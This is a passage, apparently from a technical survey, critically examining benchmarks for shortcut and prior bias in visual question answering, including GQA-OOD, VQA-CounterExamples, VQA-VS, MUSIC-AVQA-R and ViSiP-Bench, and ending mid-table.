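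With these methods, head and tail accuracy both fell by 6 to 15 points, far more than the standard error. Merely shifting the model's preference from common answers to rare ones should have raised tail accuracy, so something had damaged the models more generally. One possible cause is that some of GQA's groups are too small. Bias product and Learned-Mixin take their priors from GQA's groups, and if all the training questions in a small group have the same answer, the prior alone predicts it perfectly and the main model learns almost nothing from those questions.

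When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's question-only branch during testing instead of discarding it, tail accuracy returned to 42.1%, the same as for UpDn alone. The main model had apparently come to depend on the branch for information it needed even on rare answers.

Later experiments found much smaller losses. In *Adaptive Loose Optimization for Robust Question Answering*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured a tail accuracy of 42.6% for UpDn alone and 42.2% with RUBi. They also tested CF, which estimates how much the question alone contributes to a prediction and subtracts it. CF raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 from 38.0% to 54.0% but lowered its tail accuracy by 1.5 points. A variant of CF raised tail accuracy by 1.6 points, about one standard error, but did not improve UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2.

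*Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports tail accuracies of 43.4% for RUBi and 40.7% for Learned-Mixin with the penalty, both close to the 42.1% for UpDn alone. The large losses in the first study therefore probably depended on how it implemented the methods. Still, in all three studies, large gains on VQA-CP did not bring similar gains on rare answers.

GenB, the method introduced in *Generative Bias*, did better. It trains a bias model to imitate the main model's answers from the question and random noise in place of the image. The main model then gets less credit for answers that the bias model predicts easily. GenB raised tail accuracy to 45.6% and head accuracy from 49.2% to 51.8%. Both rose, so the gain cannot come only from preferring rare answers. But GenB gained only 3.5 points on the tail, compared with 19 on VQA-CP v2, and its accuracy on VQA v2 was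 almost 6 points lower than UpDn's.

### Groups with only two answers

Yes/no questions are a problem here too, because in any two-answer group that the entropy rule keeps, the head always consists of the more common answer and the tail of the other one. The average count in such a group is half the number of questions, so an answer belongs to the tail if it is correct for at most 60% of them. The entropy rule keeps the group only if the more common answer is correct for more than about 68%.

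| Program | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the common answer | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Follows an 80% detector | 80% | 80% |
| Always gives the rare answer | 0% | 100% |

The last program would rank highest on tail accuracy alone. In two-answer groups, head and tail accuracy are the recalls of the two answers, so their average is the balanced accuracy. This average is 50% for all three programs that ignore the image. An evaluator should use it for two-answer groups and tail accuracy for groups with many answers.

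This weakens one of the findings about LXMERT. Kervadec and colleagues wanted to know when the model reasons and when it relies on bias. They acknowledged that nobody can observe this directly, so as a rule of thumb they counted a correct rare answer as a sign of reasoning, and a common answer in place of a correct rare one as a sign of bias. By this rule, LXMERT often seemed to reason on questions that involve verifying something, choosing between two options or combining two conditions. It seemed more biased on open questions and comparisons.

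On tail questions with two possible answers, random guessing gives the rare answer half the time, so the rule would count half of the guesses as reasoning. If a program always gave the rare answer, the rule would count all of its answers as reasoning. On an open question with 20 possible answers, a random guess is right only 5% of the time. The measured rate of "reasoning" would therefore be higher on two-answer questions even if the model had no more skill there.

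One question in the benchmark is "Is the shirt brown or blue?", where brown is the rare answer. LXMERT got it right, but a random guess between the two colors would be right half the time. LXMERT may well be good at such questions, but showing this would also require its accuracy when the common answer is correct. The result for comparison questions is also uncertain, because they make up only 1% of the tail questions.

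### Whether rare answers are a more natural test

Kervadec and colleagues prefer testing on rare answers to using the handmade shift in VQA-CP for two reasons. Real data have common and rare answers, but the usual answers seldom reverse. Researchers can also design a method around a known reversal, and the method may then fail under any other shift. In their survey *Robust Visual Question Answering*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeat both objections and present GQA-OOD as a response. They also encourage more work on it, because few researchers had tested their methods on anything but VQA-CP.

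GQA-OOD avoids a handmade reversal between training and test, but its questions are less natural than those in VQA-CP because software generated them, while people wrote the ones in VQA-CP. Tail accuracy also reflects an artificial shift, since it leaves out the most common answers, and a user will encounter red roses as well as blue ones. The advantage of GQA-OOD is that it gives the same trained model separate scores for common and rare answers, so the user can weight them to suit the expected mix. If 10% of the questions have rare answers, LXMERT's expected accuracy is 0.9 × 57.7 + 0.1 × 49.8, or about 57%.

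A more serious objection is that questions with rare answers may also be harder, and their labels are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 950 of 1,000 roses are red and 50 are blue, and annotators mislabel 2% of each color as the other. They then label 19 red roses "blue" and one blue rose "red". As a result, 28% of the 68 roses labelled "blue" are really red, while only about 0.1% of those labelled "red" are really blue. A model with perfect vision would score 72% on the tail and 99.9% on the head, and look biased.

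Kervadec and colleagues trained a model, VIS-ORACLE, that receives the objects and attributes from the scene graph instead of the photograph. Its accuracy stayed nearly the same however rare the answers were, and they take this as evidence that a model with perfect visual input can learn to reason with much less reliance on bias. The result also suggests that the benchmark's rare-answer questions do not require harder reasoning.

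However, the result cannot rule out wrong labels, because GQA's software generated the questions and answers from the same scene graphs that VIS-ORACLE receives. If a scene graph lists a red rose as blue, the model receives "blue" as input, and its answer "blue" is scored as correct. The result also leaves open whether rare things are harder to see, since VIS-ORACLE's input is a scene graph instead of a photograph. Bayes' rule also predicts a flat curve, because a prior matters less as the evidence gets better. The curve therefore fits a model that uses its prior sensibly as well as one that has stopped using it.

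People could settle part of this by answering a sample of head and tail questions while looking at the photographs. If they disagreed with the labels more often on the tail, the builder could correct those labels or report human accuracy on each part alongside model accuracy.

### Rare answers in questions about music videos

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look, Listen, and Answer*, applied the same two rules to MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about videos of musical performances. Some questions require only the sound or only the picture, while others, such as where the loudest instrument is, require both. Their test, MUSIC-AVQA-R, keeps the original training and validation sets. As *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) points out, researchers can therefore test models already trained on MUSIC-AVQA.

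MUSIC-AVQA-R also changes the wording. The original questions follow 33 templates, so Ma, Hu and colleagues used a paraphrasing tool to rewrite each test question 25 times and kept the versions that at least two of three annotators approved. This turned 9,129 questions into 211,572. The standard error still depends mostly on the original 9,129, because the roughly 23 versions of each question about the same video are not independent, although the researchers present the larger number as making the test more precise.

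The new wording also explains most of the fall in overall scores. STG, the model published with MUSIC-AVQA, dropped from 71.5% to 52.8%. A change in priors cannot account for this 19-point loss, because the annotators approved 92% of the rewritten questions, so the two tests have nearly the same mix of answers. MCCD, the method that Ma, Hu and colleagues propose, was 1.6 points behind LAVisH, the strongest earlier model, on the original test and 9.3 points ahead on the reworded test. Most of that reversal must likewise come from coping better with new wording.

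The two-answer problem returns on questions about whether something is present, where "yes" is the head and "no" is the tail:

| Model | Head ("yes") | Tail ("no") | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with attention | 87.5% | 21.1% | 54.3% |
| ConvLSTM | 60.1% | 84.8% | 72.5% |
| MCCD | 77.2% | 67.6% | 72.4% |
| LAVisH | 77.8% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

ConvLSTM has the highest tail accuracy of all the models, which Ma, Hu and colleagues mention as a sign of robustness, but it answers "no" too often, and LAVisH is better on average. The BiLSTM model is close to guessing. On comparisons between sounds, it leans toward the rare answers, scoring 21.5% on the head and 77.6% on the tail. These scores add up to 99%, and a program that chose between two answers without using the audio would total about 100%.

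Recent models score higher, but some gaps between common and rare answers remain. *Q-TriM* (2026) reports 70.9% overall, compared with 67.0% for MCCD. On counting questions that need both sound and picture, it gets 81.4% on the head and 44.2% on the tail. MCCD got 70.1% and 39.8%, so the newer model gained about 11 points on common counts but only about 4 on rare ones.

Dehdashti (2026), in *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B*, reports much higher scores, 96.5% on a sample of head questions and 95.6% on a sample of tail questions. The system passes sound from a speech-recognition model to a language model that also sees the video frames. The gap between head and tail is only 0.9 points, but this is weak evidence about new videos, because the official training and test sets share videos. A model that has already learned about a performance may easily answer a question about it, even if the answer is rare for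 that question type. Dehdashti also chose the system's design using the test questions, and about a fifth of the videos were no longer available.

Label errors may also matter here. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) uses an officially corrected version of the 9,129 original test questions, which suggests that some of the original answers that MUSIC-AVQA-R draws on were wrong.

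Another version of the dataset, MUSIC-AVQA v2.0, takes the opposite approach and balances the data. According to *Music Audio-Visual Question Answering Requires Specialized Multimodal Designs* (2025), no answer to its two-answer questions is correct more than 60% of the time. Researchers can train and test on either the biased or the balanced version. The model in *Q-TriM* did as follows:

| Training data | Biased test | Balanced test |
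|---|---|---|
| Biased | 78.4% | 75.3% |
| Balanced | 76.9% | 76.3% |

Training on the balanced data instead of the biased data raised the score by 1 point on the balanced test and lowered it by 1.5 points on the biased test. Because the model design was the same in both cases, this comparison shows how much the training priors matter. Splitting a single test into common and rare answers cannot show this.

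## Testing against several shortcuts at once

A model can do well on a shifted-prior test and still guess, because the test usually changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer. Guessing from other words in the question, or from objects in the photograph, may still work. Researchers have checked for more than one shortcut by testing models on questions for which simple rules fail, on separate sets aimed at different shortcuts, or on entirely different datasets. Most bias-reduction methods that gained 5 to 20 points on VQA-CP gain almost nothing on the first two kinds of test, and some lose accuracy.

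### How removing one shortcut can expose another

Suppose a model adds up three kinds of evidence about an answer. What it recognizes in the picture is worth 2 points and always supports the right answer. The other two kinds are shortcuts: the opening words of the question, worth 6 points, and the mere presence of certain objects, worth 3. Each shortcut supports the right answer for some questions and counts against it for others. The model is right when the total is above zero.

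| Shortcuts that support the right answer | Total with both shortcuts | Total without the opening words |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only the objects | 2 − 6 + 3 = −1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only the opening words | 2 + 6 − 3 = 5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Neither | 2 − 6 − 3 = −7 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

If the opening words of questions mislead throughout a test, a model that stops relying on them scores higher, because it now correctly answers the questions where the objects help. But it starts to fail on questions where the objects mislead and the opening words used to lead it to the right answer. A test like VQA-CP has few such questions.

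Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found this effect in image classifiers and named it after the arcade game. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that a simple linear model follows an additive rule like the one above, then tests the prediction on photographs of birds. In the training pictures, both the background and a watermark usually matched the kind of bird. Training on pictures with randomized backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst group of test pictures from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing both raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%. The shortcuts in this experiment were artificial, so we can't use it to estimate how common the effect is in visual question answering.

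### Mining rules from the training data

In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2 for shortcuts automatically. They reduced each training example to the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the photograph, and the correct answer. This discarded word order and object positions. A standard algorithm then looked for combinations that occur often, and each combination that included an answer became a rule. One rule gives the answer "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket.

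A rule's support is the number of examples that meet its conditions, and its confidence is the share of those examples for which its answer is correct. The tennis rule has a support of 667 in the training set and a confidence of 98.05%, so it is right 654 times and wrong 13 times. In the validation set, it is right for 288 of 291 questions. One exception asks which sport the field in the background is for, and the answer is "soccer" even though there is a racket in the picture.

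Dancette and colleagues filtered the rules as follows:

1. Drop rules with a support below about 8 examples or a confidence below 30%.
2. If two rules have the same conditions but different answers, keep the one with the higher confidence. If "is" and "there" lead to "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, only the "yes" rule stays.
3. Drop a rule if a simpler one gives the same answer with higher confidence. A rule that answers "yes" to "is", "there" and "cat" with 60% confidence goes, because the rule without "cat" has 70%.

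This left about 1.12 million rules, more than twice the number of training questions. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the rest, about 90%, use both. Those counts partly reflect how many ways there are to combine words with objects, and many of the rules are near-duplicates. But even counting only the most confident rule that applies to each example, about 92% of the rules use both.

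The test, VQA-CounterExamples, consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. For another 147,681 questions, labelled "easy", at least one rule is right. No rule applies to the remaining 3,375. Most yes/no questions count as easy because, with only two possible answers, some rule is nearly always right. A model can therefore gain less by inverting its yes/no priors than it can on VQA-CP. The questions come from the ordinary validation set, so an evaluator can test any model trained on VQA v2 without retraining it.

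### Scores on questions where the rules fail

The next table shows scores for models trained on VQA v2, except in the last column, which shows scores for copies trained on VQA-CP. BLOCK combines the question and the image in a more complex way than UpDn, and ViLBERT is pre-trained on images with captions. CSS adds training examples with important words or objects hidden. LfF trains a second model to pick up easy patterns and gives more weight to the examples that the second model gets wrong.

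| Model | Counterexamples | Easy | All | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules alone | 0.00% | 61.13% | 42.26% | 22.64% |
| Blind model | 11.59% | 58.61% | 44.12% | 15.95% |
| UpDn | 33.91% | 76.69% | 63.52% | 39.74% |
| BLOCK | 32.91% | 77.65% | 63.89% | 38.69% |
| ViLBERT | 39.24% | 80.50% | 67.77% | |
| UpDn with RUBi | 32.25% | 75.03% | 61.88% | 44.23% |
| UpDn, all answers pushed towards zero | 33.26% | 76.18% | 62.96% | 48.50% |
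| UpDn with Learned-Mixin+H | 34.26% | 73.12% | 61.15% | 52.05% |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin+H and CSS | 34.36% | 62.08% | 53.55% | 58.95% |
| UpDn with LfF | 34.27% | 76.60% | 63.57% | 39.49% |
| UpDn with the random-image regularizer | 34.41% | 76.21% | 63.34% | 55.37% |

UpDn scores 43 points lower on the counterexamples than on the easy questions. Dancette and colleagues take drops like this as a sign that the models exploit shortcuts, but questions that no simple rule can answer are probably also harder. Agreement between models and individual rules is better evidence. One rule answers "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the photograph contains a man, a hand and a surfboard. It applies to 55 validation questions and is wrong for 7. UpDn and ViLBERT answer "surfing" to all 55, while the blind model agrees with the rule only 24% of the time.

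Such examples come from searching a million rules for those that agree best with the models, and some published examples apply to as few as three questions. A few counterexamples also come from mistakes by the object detector, such as labelling a scooter as a skateboard. A model that answers "skateboarding" there may simply have misread the picture.

No bias-reduction method gains more than half a point on the counterexamples. The random-image regularizer gains 0.50 points, compared with almost 16 on VQA-CP. Dancette and colleagues suspect that these methods benefit from the reversed priors in VQA-CP, which VQA v2 does not have. Another likely reason for the small gains is that most of the methods try to stop models from guessing from the question alone, while most of the rules also use the image.

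Even the small gains are unreliable. When Dancette and colleagues repeated the test on VQA v1, the random-image regularizer lost 0.62 points. When they used human labels for the objects in VQA v2 instead of the detector's, Learned-Mixin+H with CSS went from a gain of 0.45 points to a loss of 0.50. Only LfF improved both the counterexample score and the overall score in all three versions of the test, and always by less than half a point.

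### One test set for each shortcut

VQA-CounterExamples combines all its rules in one score, so a low score does not show which kind of shortcut caused it. VQA-VS, the benchmark from *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, has separate test sets for nine kinds of shortcut. Si and colleagues pooled the 658,111 labelled questions in VQA v2 and divided them at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for an in-distribution test. They drew all nine shifted sets from the test questions, so the same trained model can be evaluated on all ten test sets.

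Each question gets nine labels. One is its question type. Another is its keyword, the word outside the opening phrase that has the strongest association with the correct answer. Si and colleagues measure this with mutual information:

MI(w, a) = log [ f(w, a) / (f(w) · f(a) / K) ]

Here f(w) is the number of questions that contain word w, f(a) is the number with answer a, f(w, a) is the number with both, and K is the total number of questions. The denominator is how many questions would have both by chance. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions contain "banana" and 50 have the answer "yellow". One question would have both by chance, so if 15 do, the ratio is 15. If "table" occurs in 40 questions, 4 of them with the answer "yellow", its ratio is only 2. The keyword of "What color is the banana on the table?" is therefore "banana".

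The key object is the object in the photograph most strongly associated with the answer, out of 81 kinds of object. The other labels are a pair of keywords, a pair of key objects, and the possible combinations of question type, keyword and key object. Within each group of questions that share a label, the shifted set keeps only the rare answers, chosen by the rule from GQA-OOD.

The correct answer helps decide the keyword, so the keyword sets can miss some of the most misleading questions. For example, the question "What color is the truck next to the bananas?" might lead a model to answer "yellow" because of the word "bananas", when the correct answer is "red". But if "truck" is more strongly associated with "red", the question goes into the "truck" group. If "red" is a common answer in that group, the question is left out of the test.

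### Which methods improve on which sets

The table gives UpDn's accuracy and how many points each alternative gains or loses, averaged over four seeds. Learned-Mixin+H takes its biased predictions from the question type. Si and colleagues also built a variant that takes these predictions from a model trained on the whole question.

| Test set | Questions | UpDn | Learned-Mixin+H | Whole-question variant | LXMERT |
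|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 23,816 | 32.43% | +0.93 | −1.01 | +4.03 |
| Keyword | 27,730 | 45.10% | −1.13 | +0.13 | +6.85 |
| Two keywords | 14,358 | 56.06% | −1.30 | +0.51 | +8.11 |
| Question type and keyword | 17,630 | 55.29% | −2.06 | +0.81 | +7.93 |
| Key object | 38,423 | 33.39% | +0.33 | −1.20 | +4.30 |
| Two key objects | 42,806 | 41.31% | +0.08 | −1.35 | +5.09 |
| Question type and key object | 27,484 | 46.45% | −0.30 | −1.08 | +7.09 |
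| Keyword and key object | 17,447 | 54.29% | −3.15 | +0.10 | +8.17 |
| All three | 9,249 | 56.92% | −1.95 | +0.45 | +10.52 |
| In-distribution | 164,264 | 65.20% | −8.31 | −1.19 | +7.01 |

Learned-Mixin+H gains about a point on the question-type set, where it should help most, and a third of a point on the key-object set. In the same study, it gained more than 10 points on VQA-CP v2. It also loses 8 points on ordinary questions. The whole-question variant gains on the five sets that involve keywords and loses on the other four. A third version, which takes its biased predictions from the image alone, loses on all nine. The benefit of each version therefore depends on which shortcut its designer chose.

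Some methods do badly even against the shortcut they target. RUBi raised the score of a simpler base model by 11 points on VQA-CP v2 but lowered it by 5.5 points on the question-type set. Another method, LPF, makes the model learn less from common training examples. Strengthening this effect raised its VQA-CP score from 52.07% to 55.67% but lowered its average on the nine sets from 45.03% to 43.31%. Si and colleagues conclude that learning less from common examples damages a model's reasoning. They used the methods' published code, developed for VQA-CP, so new settings might recover some of the losses.

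LXMERT beats UpDn on every set, by 7 points on ordinary questions and by almost as much on average across the shifted sets. The difference between ordinary and shifted scores is therefore about 18 points for both models. LXMERT is the better model overall, but these averages do not show that it relies less on shortcuts. Learned-Mixin+H has a much smaller difference, 11 points, mainly because it does so badly on ordinary questions. Measuring robustness by this difference, as Si and colleagues suggest, would therefore rank Learned-Mixin+H above LXMERT.

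### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Both benchmarks depend on a predefined list of shortcuts. Testing on a different dataset needs no such list, so it is useful against shortcuts nobody has thought of. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) trained models on each of four datasets and tested them on all four: VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome, and VizWiz, which consists of photographs and spoken questions from blind people. The models were ViLBERT and ALBEF, another pre-trained model, each in one version that picks from a fixed list of answers and one that writes its own.

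Accuracy always fell when the test came from another dataset, by at least 5.3 points. Part of the drop has nothing to do with guessing. If a model can only give the common answers from GQA, it can't score more than 36.6% on VizWiz, however well it sees. Agrawal and colleagues therefore also compared models only on questions whose answers were on both lists. These are the results for the version of ALBEF that writes its answers:

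| Test | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on VQA v2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | 62.71% | 57.33% | 5.4 |
| GQA | 65.81% | 51.72% | 14.1 |
| VizWiz | 52.85% | 28.96% | 23.9 |

Changed priors explain some of what remains. A version of ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" on Visual Genome when the answer was "1". ALBEF tended to lose the most accuracy on answers that were rarer in the other training set, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 to 0.55. Unfamiliar wording also explains some of it. VQA v2 mostly asks what someone is sitting on when the answer is "chair", while GQA asks what kind of furniture something is, and ViLBERT's accuracy on "chair" fell from 48% to 38%.

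Automatic scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. In Visual Genome, for example, "on table" is marked correct but "table" is not. When people judged ViLBERT's answers instead, accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points, and on most of the datasets it rose more for models trained on a different dataset. The models still did worse on unfamiliar datasets, but the drop was smaller than under automatic scoring. An evaluator should have people check a sample of the answers before attributing a drop to shortcuts.

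The result also depends on which datasets the evaluator chooses, so testing only one pair of training and test sets can mislead. *MedProb* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal representations of a medical question-answering model. A classifier trained on pathology questions scored 57%, against 50% for guessing, on SLAKE, a set of questions mostly about radiology. One trained on another radiology set scored 75% on SLAKE.

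A good score on another dataset is also ambiguous, because the two datasets may share a shortcut. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) studied models that find answers in a passage of text. They measured reliance on a shortcut by splitting the test questions in two by a feature, such as how close the answer is to words from the question, and comparing accuracy on the two parts. Training methods that reduced this difference often lowered accuracy on other datasets, and sometimes a model that relied more on a shortcut did better on them. Models trained on those other datasets often relied on the same features to a similar degree.

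*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapted a model to questions about how objects relate to each other, and the model's accuracy on a set of counting questions rose from 36% to 75%. A rise that large on a different kind of question could come from learning to answer in the expected format, although the paper takes gains on new datasets as a sign of better general ability rather than a fit to the first dataset's answers. The same model gained only 1.3 points on a set of mathematics questions.

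### Overlapping and missing shortcuts

The nine test sets in VQA-VS overlap, so their results are not independent. For example, 79% of the question-type set also belongs to the key-object set, probably because certain objects go with certain questions, such as people with "who is". Learned-Mixin+H gained most on these two sets, so its gain on the key-object set may be largely the same gain counted twice. An evaluator could check this by scoring the 5,000 or so questions that are only in the question-type set. Shortcuts can also interact. *MiMu* (2025) reports that its method works less well when a dataset combines several shortcuts than when it has only one, though its explanation is still a guess.

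Any list of shortcuts will leave some out. VQA-VS recognizes only 81 kinds of objects, and neither it nor VQA-CounterExamples accounts for their position in the photograph. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests only confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those can lead it to rely on unknown ones. Alavi tested this by adding eight artificial shortcuts, such as a colored border, to pictures of cats and dogs and randomizing four of them in training. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

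### Average or worst case

With many test sets, researchers usually want one number for ranking models. Si and colleagues chose the average over their nine sets, and *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) likewise includes an average over nine other datasets in its main results. The alternative is to report the lowest score. On VQA-VS, the choice changes the ranking:

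| Model | Average of nine sets | Lowest set | Worst change from UpDn |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 46.80% | 32.43% | |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 45.85% | 33.36% | −3.15 |
| Whole-question variant | 46.51% | 31.42% | −1.35 |
| SSL | 45.62% | 31.41% | −1.50 |
| LXMERT | 53.70% | 36.46% | +4.03 |

UpDn beats Learned-Mixin+H on average, but Learned-Mixin+H has the better lowest score.

An average depends on which sets the builder included. Five of the nine sets in VQA-VS involve keywords. The whole-question variant beats UpDn by 0.4 points on those five and trails it by 1.2 points on the other four, so at the same rates it would have come out ahead if the benchmark had more than twelve keyword sets instead of five. A researcher who keeps choosing settings by the average will also tend to find methods that suit the shortcuts with the most sets, much as happened with question types on VQA-CP.

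Huang and colleagues trained the model PaliGemma on VQA v2 in several ways and tested it on nine other datasets. Two of the methods, SPD and FTP, limit how far training can move the model from its pre-trained state, and FTP is the stricter of the two.

| Training method | In-distribution | Average of nine sets | Average without VQA-CP | Lowest set (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.29% | 62.64% | 59.69% | 22.92% |
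| SPD | 87.39% | 63.55% | 60.59% | 23.05% |
| FTP | 81.77% | 62.18% | 59.77% | 25.67% |

FTP's average is slightly below that of ordinary training, but slightly above it if we leave out VQA-CP, whose questions overlap with the training data here. SPD has the best average with or without VQA-CP, while FTP scores highest of the methods on the hardest set.

When models are ranked by their lowest score, a model can't make up for a bad failure on one set with gains on the others. In Alavi's linear model, accuracy on the worst combination of shortcuts also never falls as training removes more shortcuts, although accuracy on other combinations can. But the lowest score often just reflects which test is hardest. On VQA-VS, every model that Si and colleagues compared scored lowest on the question-type set, so ranking by the lowest score would reduce nine tests to a test of one shortcut. In Huang's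 comparison, every trained model scored lowest on VizWiz, which has so many blurred and badly lit photographs that a low score there may have little to do with shortcuts.

Comparing a method's score on each set with the ordinary model's score on the same set avoids much of this problem, because a set that is hard for every model no longer determines the method's result. By this measure, Learned-Mixin+H does worst in the VQA-VS table, losing more than 3 points on one set. Small differences still need to be checked with several seeds, since the worst of nine noisy changes will usually look like a loss even if the method has no effect.

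Alavi recommends reporting results for every group, and for a benchmark with nine or ten sets the full table is short enough to print. A builder can also keep private one test set that targets a shortcut not on the published list and shares few questions with the other sets. If a method improves the public average but not the private score, researchers have probably fitted it to the list.

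## Testing models whose training data are unknown

VQA-CP works because the evaluator decides what goes into the training set. With a large pretrained model, nobody outside the developer can choose the training data, or even count the answers in it. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, add that many test questions now come from exams, textbooks and web pages that the model may already have seen.

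When a model's training data are unknown, evaluators show it pictures that contradict the usual answer, such as a black swan, and check whether it reports what is in the picture. In one such test from October 2026, even GPT-5.5, the best of 24 models, gave the usual answer 26% of the time. A model may give the usual answer because its prior outweighs the picture, but it may also have missed the unusual detail, followed a hint in the prompt or have a bias toward option A.

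### How ViSiP-Bench finds what each model expects

ViSiP-Bench, the benchmark from *Seeing is Believing*, has 4,500 questions with four options each. Its builders had a language model list 1,200 common expectations, such as water flowing downward, and three rare but real exceptions to each. They looked for photographs of the exceptions and generated images when they could not find enough. Reviewers rejected questions that hinted at something odd, such as "What is unusual about the color of the rose?"

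Six models tested without images agreed on fewer than 80% of test items, although earlier benchmarks assumed that all models have the same answer priors. Models could also answer over 15% of the items in earlier benchmarks correctly without an image. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses or followed hints in the questions, and others matched the model's prior even though they were unusual. For example, one small model gave pink the highest prior as the color of dolphins.

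Neither figure is as striking as it sounds. Random guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, so 15% may include a lot of luck. Two models with only weak preferences will also disagree often, even if neither has a firm belief. But both figures are good reasons to measure each model's expectation separately, which the builders do as follows:

1. Ask the question without the image, telling the model to guess if it cannot see one. Its choice is the expected answer.
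2. Ask again with the image, using the same prompt.
3. Drop the questions that the model got right without the image.

The prior adherence rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model repeats its expected answer after seeing the image. Filtered accuracy is the share it gets right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without the images and gets 4 right. Removing those 4 leaves 96. With the images, it gets 60 of the 96 right, repeats its expected answer on 30 and switches to another wrong answer on 6. Its prior adherence rate is 30/96, or 31%, and its filtered accuracy is 60/96, or 62.5%.

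Visual information gain measures how much the image changes the model's confidence in the correct answer. Write p₀ for the probability of the correct answer without the image and p₁ for its probability with the image. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

gain = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Suppose a model gives "black" a probability of 5% before it sees the swan and 40% afterwards, but still answers "white". The model simply fails on the other two measures, but its gain is 2.5, so the odds of the correct answer rose almost 13-fold. For a model that follows Bayes' rule, the gain depends only on how much better the image fits the correct answer than the alternatives. With two options, the prior cancels out completely. The gain is therefore closer to a measure of detection than of the threshold.

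The gain also depends on how extreme the model's probabilities are. Going from 5% to 95% is a gain of 5.9, and going from 0.1% to 99.9% is a gain of 13.8, although the model's answers are the same in both cases. LLaVA-OneVision 72B has a larger average gain than Qwen3.5-9B (7.7 compared with 5.2) but a lower filtered accuracy (32% compared with 39%). Calculating the gain requires the model's probabilities, so the builders could not do it for the three proprietary models.

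### What the results support

| Model | Right without the image | Adherence | Filtered accuracy | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 26.01% | 69.94% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 28.64% | 68.00% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 30.44% | 65.87% | 3.7% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 102 | 30.04% | 63.01% | 7.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 381 | 72.11% | 21.45% | 6.4% |

Without the image, the 24 models got only 22 to 381 questions right, while random guessing would get 1,125, so the questions do evoke wrong expectations. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept most of their accuracy on ordinary benchmarks without the images. The models' mistakes also fit the idea of a conflict between expectation and image. About 87% of GPT-5.5's mistakes match its expected answer, compared with a third if it chose among the three wrong options at random.

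The filtering gives each model a slightly different test. It removes at most 61 questions from the tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined, so even in the worst case GPT-5.5 would still lead by more than 3 points on the questions they share. InternVL3 38B leads Qwen2.5-VL 72B by only 1.6 points, and the filtering removes almost 120 questions from each of their tests, so it could determine which of them scores higher. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing models only on questions that none of them got right without the image.

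The builders conclude that adherence does not improve with scale. Their own results suggest otherwise:

| Model family | Smallest model | Its adherence | Largest model | Its adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 2B | 51.5% | 38B | 30.0% |
| InternVL3 | 2B | 62.8% | 78B | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B | 63.2% | 72B | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B | 59.4% | 8B | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 55.6% | 27B | 39.3% |
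| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B | 72.1% | 72B | 59.5% |

Overall adherence falls at every step up in size within a family except one, where it rises by 0.15 points. The builders' narrower claim may still be true. They report that the share of questions on which the image barely changes the model's confidence does not shrink with size, and even grows in some families. Adherence also depends on more than size, since the largest LLaVA-OneVision model has higher adherence than the smallest InternVL3.5 model.

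The exact percentages need some caution, because the results for the six question categories are inconsistent with the overall results. GPT-5.5's adherence averages 19% across the categories but is 26% overall. Part of this gap could arise if the harder categories contain more questions. But differences in category size cannot explain why InternVL3 78B's adherence is about 2 points lower than the 38B model's in every category, yet slightly higher overall. Both sets of results show adherence falling with size.

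### Why two options are not enough

When a question has only two options, filtered accuracy equals one minus adherence. The model's expected answer was wrong, so any different answer it gives after seeing the image must be right. A program that ignored the image and always rejected its expected answer would therefore score 100%. Yes/no questions cause the same inversion problem on VQA-CP.

With four options, a program that chose at random among the other three would have an adherence of 0% and a filtered accuracy of 33%. Five of the 24 models have a lower filtered accuracy than that. A program that chose the option the model found least likely without the image might do much better, because the builders told annotators to make the three wrong options fit common expectations, so the right answer may be the least expected one. An evaluator can run this second program on the probabilities from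 the first step and report its score, as with the inverted guesser on VQA-CP.

The number of questions a model gets right without the image is also a useful warning sign. The builders applied several bias-reduction methods to Qwen3-VL 8B. One of them penalizes answers that the model favors when the image is empty:

| Training | Adherence | Right without the image | MMMU-Pro |
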